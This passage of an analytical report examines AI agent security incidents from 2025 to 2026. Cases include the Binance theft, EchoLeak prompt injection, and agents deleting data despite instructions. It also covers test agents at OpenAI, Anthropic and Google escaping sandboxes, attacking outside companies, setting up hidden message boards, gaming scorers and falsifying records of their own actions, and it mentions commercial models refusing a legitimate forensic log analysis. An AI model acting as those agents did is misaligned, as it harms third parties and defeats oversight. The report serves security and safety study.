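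They do not forecast that agent incidents will be rare or mild. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad range of defences, of which making the models behave well is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central, which suggests they do not expect society to cope as it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already warned readers that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they count the internet as a normal technology, and the internet made the NotPetya cyberattack possible.

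Organisations' slowness can also increase the risk, because a company that takes years to redesign its payment process around an agent may take just as long to redesign its access controls. A security failure also doesn't require company-wide adoption, since one employee can connect an assistant to a mailbox in a few minutes.

### How much carries over to deployed agents

The NCSC's statement describes criminals and states using AI to break into systems, and VulnCheck's figures count software flaws that attackers exploit. Neither measures how often a company's own agent fails, and their relevance to such failures depends on how the failures happen.

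They carry over best to cases where an outsider steals the login of the account that runs an agent, because this is an ordinary break-in except that it gives the attacker access to an agent. They also cover conventional programming flaws in agent products. Poireault reports that attackers have already exploited flaws in agents, AI gateways and workflow tools.

These figures and precautions carry over badly to prompt injection. The register may list a supplier's fix to one product, but a model's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads is not a single flaw that can be given one entry. If attackers used it to hijack ten thousand assistants, VulnCheck's percentage might not change. Precautions at the edge of the network don't help much either, because a hijacked agent is already inside and has valid credentials. Least privilege still works, because an agent with access to one folder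 can leak only that folder.

Attackers' limited capacity does not restrain incidents in which an agent breaks its limits unprompted or destroys something by mistake, but familiar weaknesses still matter in these cases. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Removing those credentials would have better protected a company against the models as well as against criminals.

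The NCSC treats deployed agents as different from ordinary software. Its guidance, written with counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warns of overly broad access, unpredictable behaviour and actions that happen faster than people can review them (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) said that the summer's incidents might not apply broadly to businesses that don't test the hacking skills of frontier models. The tests differed greatly from ordinary office use, and developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards in some of them. Rocky Giglio, who runs the consultancy Cloud Security Pros, called the answer for most companies "almost too simple, which is good security practice", but added that agents need some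 new controls.

Others in the same article were more concerned. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a one-off flaw, and several worried about how ordinary firms would manage if laboratories with sophisticated safety teams could not. These people sell security services, so warnings suit their business. That gives slightly more weight to their admission that the developers' incidents may not generalise.

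### Averages and extremes

A low rate of harm per flaw, or per agent, is weak evidence about the rare event that causes most of the damage. The CrowdStrike outage would have added nothing to VulnCheck's count, because no attacker exploited anything. NotPetya reached Ukraine's companies mainly through one supplier's updates, and one more entry among the thousands in that count would not have stood out.

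Typical incidents can be a very poor guide to the largest ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 agent incidents happen each year, each costs at least $100,000, and the chance of one costing more than *x* dollars is (100,000/*x*)^*a*. The larger *a* is, the faster that chance falls as *x* grows.

| Exponent *a* | Loss in the median incident | Chance in a year of at least one loss above $1 billion |
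|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about $160,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1 | $200,000 | about 10% |

Typical incidents look almost the same in these two worlds, although the risk of a disaster is about a hundred times higher in the second. A complete record of losses would help to tell them apart, but companies seldom publish what an incident cost them. In both worlds, doubling the number of incidents roughly doubles the small chance of a disaster. Faster and cheaper attacks therefore make a disaster more likely even if they aren't novel, because there are more of them.

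Organisations can limit losses directly. If an agent needs a second approval to pay out more than $10,000 a day, losses from its unapproved payments cannot exceed that amount, whatever the agent reads. Banks have long put similar limits on their staff. But one company's limit does not cap total losses when the same cause affects thousands of companies, so whether incidents stay manageable depends heavily on whether failures spread.

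### Whether organisations follow the practice

When the NCSC says that best practice could have prevented an attack, it implies that the victim was not following it. In early November its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk was growing because organisations had "for far too long" tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find on an enormous scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap". If companies left familiar weaknesses open for years when attacks were slow, their knowing the remedies is weak evidence that they will apply them to agents. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO told Alspach that controls on agents "are still lagging".

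Good practice has also become harder to follow. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month on average, so October's release alone contained more than a year's worth at the old rate. CISA now gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, but attacks could begin before then. Cornelißen cites a CrowdStrike finding that, where a working demonstration of an attack was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

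None of this refutes the claim that known precautions work, but it does make the prediction conditional. Incidents will probably stay manageable if organisations take the precautions security teams have long recommended. A pessimist like Rehberger could agree and still expect a disaster, because his complaint is that organisations don't take those precautions.

### A calm that may be out of date

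The calm that supports this view has already ended for conventional attacks. In late September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing repairs at record rates but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. In early November, experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported its marked rise and dated the start to September. The earlier accounts may have found no such rise partly because attacks had not yet been noticed.

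Attackers' tools are changing too. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organisations to reconsider their risk. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC wanted IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

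For deployed agents, the more important change is their growing access, on which Rehberger's argument depends. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from agents that had less access, and we can learn little about an agent that can make payments from a million harmless runs of one that could only suggest code.

That is a reason to give the record less weight, but not to ignore it. By December, some agents had had broad access to mail and files for months, and each additional month without a large loss should make pessimists less confident. The best evidence would be a record grouped by level of access, such as the ability to make payments or delete backups, showing how many agents had that access, how long they had been running, and what had gone wrong.

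## What has gone wrong with agents in ordinary use

The most expensive case on the public record is the theft from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on 29 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) puts the loss at $6.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) and calls the theft possibly the largest financial theft ever. It is less clear whether a deployed agent also failed, because the public accounts describe the tool only vaguely.

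### How the thieves got into Binance

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer searched the web for Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, and downloaded a copy that attackers had tampered with. Security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, according to Binance's initial report of 3 November (Binance, 2026), but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets.

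In September they contacted a second engineer through a real job site. After two interviews with the staff of a made-up company, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment installed malware that the computer's security software missed.

On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more machines, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and the other to a colleague. On the wallet engineer's machine they found a token that let its holder start new programs inside Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged on to the colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials to start a program of their own, and gained access to the service that signs transfers out of the exchange's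 wallets.

### Four hours of transfers

Starting at 20:05 UTC, attackers transferred 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of Binance's hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) in four minutes. An internal alert about large transfers then prompted an investigation, but the attackers went on to take other currencies, including 18,270 bitcoin.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued because the attackers had used the signing service to give their own program partial control over one of the wallets. This permission was on the Ethereum blockchain, so it stayed valid when Binance shut down its withdrawal system. Binance also divided control of this wallet among several parties instead of using a single private key. That usually makes theft harder, but here it meant that nobody could cancel the permission immediately, and staff had to work out a special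 procedure. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance cleared the permission at 00:10.

Binance put the affected assets at $6.34 billion and said it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45%. The remaining $3.5 billion would still be well above the $1 billion threshold for a large-scale incident. Analysts cited by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) said the thieves had moved more than $600 million by late November through THORChain, which exchanges cryptocurrencies without identifying its users.

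Binance promised to cover the whole loss and said it had replaced 98% of the missing tokens within two days. Nervous customers still withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack, but Says Customer Outflows Are Stabilising* (2026). Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the tool's access controls, replaced the affected computers, and revoked the engineers' old credentials.

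### Agent failure or ordinary theft?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so it could benefit from concern about fake interviews, but he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the attackers' use of AI.

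Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed attackers' use of AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may be true in general, but the only AI known to have played a part in this attack is Binance's own. His explanation is also more comfortable for the exchange than weak internal controls would be.

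Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed the hack on employees writing software by describing it to an AI. The clearest link to this practice is the June download, since the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool. But the malware came with the installer, so someone installing any other program from Homebrew could have made the same mistake.

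Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said the theft might be connected to overly broad access that Binance granted when it introduced its internal AI tools. InternetUA, which took the remark from Yahoo Finance, reported that investigators had not yet confirmed the technical cause.

Muncaster and AsiaOne report only that the attackers used the tool to take over two computers. The tool may have been an agent that could run commands on colleagues' machines and did so because the request came from a valid account, in which case the attackers hijacked it through a stolen login. It may instead have been a poorly protected program with connections to many computers, and the language model inside it may have made no difference. Prompt injection is also possible, but neither account mentions it. He's remark and the rebuilt access controls both suggest that the problem was what the tool could reach,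 rather than how its model interpreted text.

The evidence is mixed on whether the thieves needed the AI tool. They had a foothold on the second engineer's computer from September, but they took over the two wallet engineers' machines only when they used the tool on 20 October. That suggests the tool gave them something they lacked. But they had already got into one wallet engineer's computer in June without it, so they might have found another way.

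The theft is best described as conventional, with the victim's AI tool involved in one step. It supports the pessimists' claim that companies give AI tools dangerous access, and it shows that a single victim can lose billions. But it's poor evidence that attackers can cause a disaster by misleading a model.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Segal calls the Binance incident the first large one in which public information gives any reason to ask what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. An earlier case that comes close is the August 2025 theft of data from customers of Drift, a chat agent made by Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and refer promising visitors to the sales team. To do that, Drift held tokens that gave it access to each business's account with Salesforce, which stores customer records.

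The attackers bypassed the chat agent. They had got into Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, and from there reached the cloud systems where Drift kept its tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to copy records from Salesforce accounts, and then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. These included security companies such as Cloudflare, which found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft took the product offline in early September.

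The Drift theft was clearly large-scale, with over 700 victims. As in Binance's case, it is debatable whether this was an agent incident, since an ordinary web form with the same connection to Salesforce would have exposed the same records. But businesses gave Drift the tokens so that it could act for them, and many other agents need similar tokens to be useful. A thief who steals an agent's credentials can do whatever the agent could do without going through the model, so the model's refusals can't prevent misuse.

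### A flaw without known victims

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is much closer to what Willison and Rehberger fear. Copilot answers questions using its user's email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security announced that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the user one email, which the user didn't have to open. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents, treat the email's text as instructions, and send private data to the outsider.

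Microsoft rated the flaw critical. It fixed the flaw on its own servers before the announcement, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customer had been affected.

EchoLeak shows that prompt injection worked against a widely used office product from a company with a large security staff, though it doesn't show how often criminals use the technique. As with the flaws on Willison's list, researchers seem to have found this one before criminals did. But a successful theft might leave few traces, because Copilot would be reading files it was allowed to read. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that there were none than it would be if the harm were a deleted database.

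### Deletions without an attacker

When an agent destroys something, its owner usually notices. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

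The agent then replied that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Until then, the main protection for the live data had been an instruction in the conversation, which the agent could violate.

A similar accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, the free personal assistant, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It had worked well on a small test mailbox. Yue's real mailbox was so large that the agent had to replace the older part of its text with a summary, which left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting mail. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and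 Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any developer tool could have done the same. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems.

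Amazon is right that the permissions were too broad, but the agent also made a poor decision. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before choosing that as a repair. The damage in Lemkin's and Yue's cases also required both a poor decision and enough access to carry it out, and in all three cases the agent's owner was the main victim.

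### OpenClaw's many small exposures

OpenClaw's other problems are hard to count as one incident. People install it on their own computers and often connect it to their messages, files and passwords. At the end of January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 copies that anyone could reach online. Attackers could probe these copies but not necessarily take them over, since many still required a login.

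OpenClaw's add-ons were a more direct danger. Anybody can publish "skills" in its public library, which are instructions and code that let the agent do a new task. The security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills in the library and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Most tried to install software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. OpenClaw's maintainers later began scanning new skills for malware.

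Nobody has published a reliable total for the losses. Willison reported that some users lost Bitcoin wallets, but there is no public evidence that any one add-on seriously harmed a hundred organisations. Installing software from strangers was dangerous long before agents existed, but a bad add-on can reach more in OpenClaw because the owner has already gathered passwords, mail and files in one place for the agent to use.

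### The cases compared

| Case | Access held | Immediate cause | Known damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | A worker's mail, files and chats | Prompt injection, shown by researchers | None | Microsoft fixed it centrally |
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Agent acted against an instruction | About 1,200 executives' records deleted | Rollback recovered the data |
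| Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts | Attackers stole the tokens | Data from over 700 organisations | Tokens cancelled, product taken offline |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Part of a live cloud service | Poor decision with overly broad permissions (Amazon blames only the permissions) | 13-hour interruption | Amazon added a second reviewer |
| OpenClaw add-ons, early 2026 | Owners' messages, files and passwords | Malicious add-ons | Some stolen wallets, no total | Maintainers began scanning add-ons |
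| Yue's mailbox, February 2026 | Personal email | Summary left out an instruction | Deleted mail | Yue shut the agent down |
| Binance, October 2026 | Unclear, but enough to help attackers reach two engineers' computers | Attackers used the tool from an employee's computer | $6.34 billion, 45% of it frozen or intercepted | Binance rebuilt the tool and wallet system |

### What a survey can measure

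These are only the cases that became public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 professionals in January 2026 and found that 65% of organisations had had an agent incident within a year.

If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. But people who answer a security survey about agents are more likely than most to work at companies that use them, and perhaps at companies that have had trouble with them, which would tend to raise the figure. Respondents may also not know about every incident, which would lower it.

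Even if the 65% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of how dangerous an individual agent is, because it counts organisations with at least one incident. If every agent in a company had the same independent chance *p* of an incident in a year, a company with *n* agents would have at least one incident with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability is 65% when *p* is about 19% for a company with five agents, 1% for one with a hundred, and 0.1% for one with a thousand. An annual rate of 19% per agent would be alarming, but 0.1% might be lower than the rate for the company's human staff.

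The figure also doesn't measure severity. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of a company's acceptable use policy, so it could cover both an agent opening a forbidden folder and the Binance theft. A survey of this size is also unlikely to find the disasters that matter most. If one organisation in ten thousand lost a billion dollars to an agent each year, a random sample of 418 would miss all of them about 96% of the time.

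### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents have the opposite problem, because they describe individual events but mix very different kinds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news reports. Its entry *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes AI that prevented fraud at Binance, five months before the theft. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), another entry, describes North Korean groups that used AI to deceive people and scan for weaknesses. A search for AI and stolen cryptocurrency would return both entries, but neither event is a failure of a deployed agent. AI also generated the summaries in both entries, so a researcher counting agent failures has to read the original reports and sort them by hand.

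The register of software flaws includes EchoLeak, which has no known victims, but it is not designed to record incidents like the deletion of Lemkin's data, where the agent misused access it legitimately had.

All these records depend on somebody reporting the event. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to the interview. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. The same incentive applies to an employee who connected an unapproved assistant to the company's email, and companies rarely volunteer incidents that customers haven't noticed. Thefts of a few files are therefore probably missing from the record far more often than thefts of billions.

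### Frequency, size and causes

Nobody can calculate a failure rate per agent from this evidence, because neither the number of incidents nor the number of agents is known. Small incidents are probably common. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure would have to be very wrong for them to be rare among companies that use agents heavily.

Large incidents are rare in the public record, but two may now qualify. Drift meets the threshold for victims and Binance meets the one for losses, about fourteen months apart. Each counts only if the harm depended on an agent, which is doubtful for Drift and unproven for Binance. None of the seven cases stopped an essential service for more than a day.

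In the two largest cases, attackers first broke in by conventional means and then exploited access that a company had given to an AI product. In the three deletions, an agent did something its owner did not want, and the damage stayed within one organisation or one mailbox. Prompt injection, the weakness that most worries specialists, was behind EchoLeak and many other demonstrations by researchers, but it has caused no publicly confirmed large loss.

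In all seven cases, the agent or tool could access more than its task required, or could change something important without anyone else's approval. Because the cases were chosen to differ, they cannot show which cause is most common overall. Better resistance to prompt injection would have closed the EchoLeak vulnerability, but based on what is publicly known, it would not have protected Drift's customers, and it probably would not have protected Binance.

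## When agents break bounds without an attacker

The agents that deleted Jason Lemkin's database and Summer Yue's mail were acting inside systems their owners had given them access to. In 2026, agents also broke into other companies' systems, though neither an attacker nor their operators had told them to go there. Such events are control incidents. The well-documented ones all happened while developers were training or testing models, so it isn't clear what they imply for an agent that handles a purchasing manager's mail.

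### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach. For many tasks, the agents had no direct internet access and could connect only to an internal server, from which they could download software packages. That server was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but others found the note, left their own, and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

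The tasks that started this had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI explains in the accompanying technical report that the missing file came from a protein database. A few days earlier, another agent had been given a spreadsheet to complete, but the task linked to Google Drive documents it couldn't open, so it tried to get out through the same server and failed. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible.

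Staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. Security staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and removed the exposed credentials, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

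According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board, even though on-call staff had identified it the week before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves success by submitting a "flag", secret data that only a successful attack should reveal. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some could run for days. It left out several safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

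Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents looked for ways around the task instead of giving up. On 8 July they set up a new message board on the rebuilt server, and more than fifty were posting on it within hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

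The agents used new flaws in the server to get back onto the internet. On 9 July one of them broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and agents later used it as a base. They also stored stolen material in somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and posted them on the message board.

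About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and this apparent lack of tampering kept the incident small. Only a few organisations were broken into, far fewer than the hundred needed to count as large-scale. But the agents had gained administrator rights over part of the systems of a company whose files many other companies install.

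### Two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

Meanwhile the agents had returned to OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research servers, and the same day an alert about unusual activity finally led OpenAI to stop the test. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

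Ending the incident took longer than stopping the test. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that the research model and related models were shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates the monitors' performance a little, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying what the agents had done.

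Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to analyse the log of the attack, which meant submitting the attackers' real commands. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards against hacking couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on those computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose such a model and have it ready before they need it. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats this as a general weakness of safety filters, since the same material can serve an attack or an investigation.

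### What the agents were trying to do

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They found that the agents had discovered, within hours of starting the message board, how to produce valid flags without solving their tasks. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They searched for ways to make cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer.

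OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI puts more weight than METR on the agents' search for ready-made solutions, but in both accounts the agents were only trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigators found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small experiments meant to fool the scorer.

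The agents had a narrow aim, but many joined the attack even after noting in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside the task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent accepted as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent in the same test rather than from an attacker. A few agents refused, including one that described the attack as clearly unethical and wrote "We won't".

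The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

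On 4 September Reuters reported that, in addition to the package server, OpenAI agents had also used a wiki as an unsanctioned message board. By then OpenAI had found rare cases in training of agents communicating through outside systems, usually after one agent had left a note for itself and others had found it. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training agents to work in teams. Office agents share wikis, folders and ticket systems all the time, so a company that wants to keep its agents' work separate would have to control far more than one server.

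### The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude entered the systems of a total of three real organisations.

Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had left a live connection on machines that should have been offline. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Its task was to capture a flag, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look.

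In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and got into a database of production records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

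At first Anthropic blamed the setup more than the models, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped. It revised this explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the recorded runs at chosen points, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint turned out to be largely luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again only about 5% of the time.

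Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to the models' willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

More encouragingly, stating clearly what was off limits made a large difference, at least for Opus 4.7. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of restarts when nothing had changed, in about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator explicitly forbade it.

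Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

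The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Google's case resembles Anthropic's. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three organisations during a test that Irregular ran. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found online in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time, though only after it had got in. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) treats the details as provisional because Google has published no technical report and the public accounts rest on statements to journalists. Google reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged the organisations had suffered no damage.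 According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing.

Most of these incidents became public because developers searched their own records or answered reporters' questions, so the public list is a minimum count, at least for developers that haven't done a similar search.

### Would an agent in ordinary use do the same?

Several of the models in these incidents, including Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are finished models that customers use, so Willison's suggestion that OpenAI's agents behaved badly because their model was still in training can explain only some of the incidents. The tests also had features that ordinary work increasingly shares, such as long tasks, valuable access and goals that an agent sometimes can't reach by permitted means. OpenAI's trouble started with a missing file and some links that wouldn't open,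 which are common problems in office work.

Anthropic has tested whether the behaviour depends on hacking tasks. It gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and running servers that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. In training, the same model had noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then did it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. That was correct, but the same habit would be worrying in a deployed purchasing assistant.

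However, nearly all the serious harm occurred when somebody had asked a model to attack something. For an agent told to break into a target, breaking into the wrong one is a much smaller step than it would be for an agent copying prices into a spreadsheet. For this reason, Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also unusual, because part of its training happened while agents were using OpenAI's package server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

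The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The word "could" suggests that this was the best result rather than the typical one. If a model misbehaved in 10% of such tasks without the safeguards, it would still misbehave in a thousand of every million after a hundredfold reduction. Companies that build their own agents on the same model may also not use ChatGPT's software or instructions.

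Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through the model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, which Anthropic thinks would have stopped both attacks. It would have blocked 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Another Anthropic monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

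The incident count doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have exposed the model to a real system or an impossible task. Siddik points out that neither OpenAI's record nor Anthropic's establishes a recurrence rate.

An office agent with its normal safeguards is unlikely to spend a weekend attacking another company, and the objections are strong on that point. They are weaker as reasons to doubt that an agent would exceed its permissions at all. If the permitted route to its goal is blocked, it is much more likely to use a password it happens to find, or to treat a colleague's access as its own, than to launch such an attack. All of these are control incidents, but misusing a password or a colleague's access would usually harm only the agent's owner.

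### Newer models do better in tests

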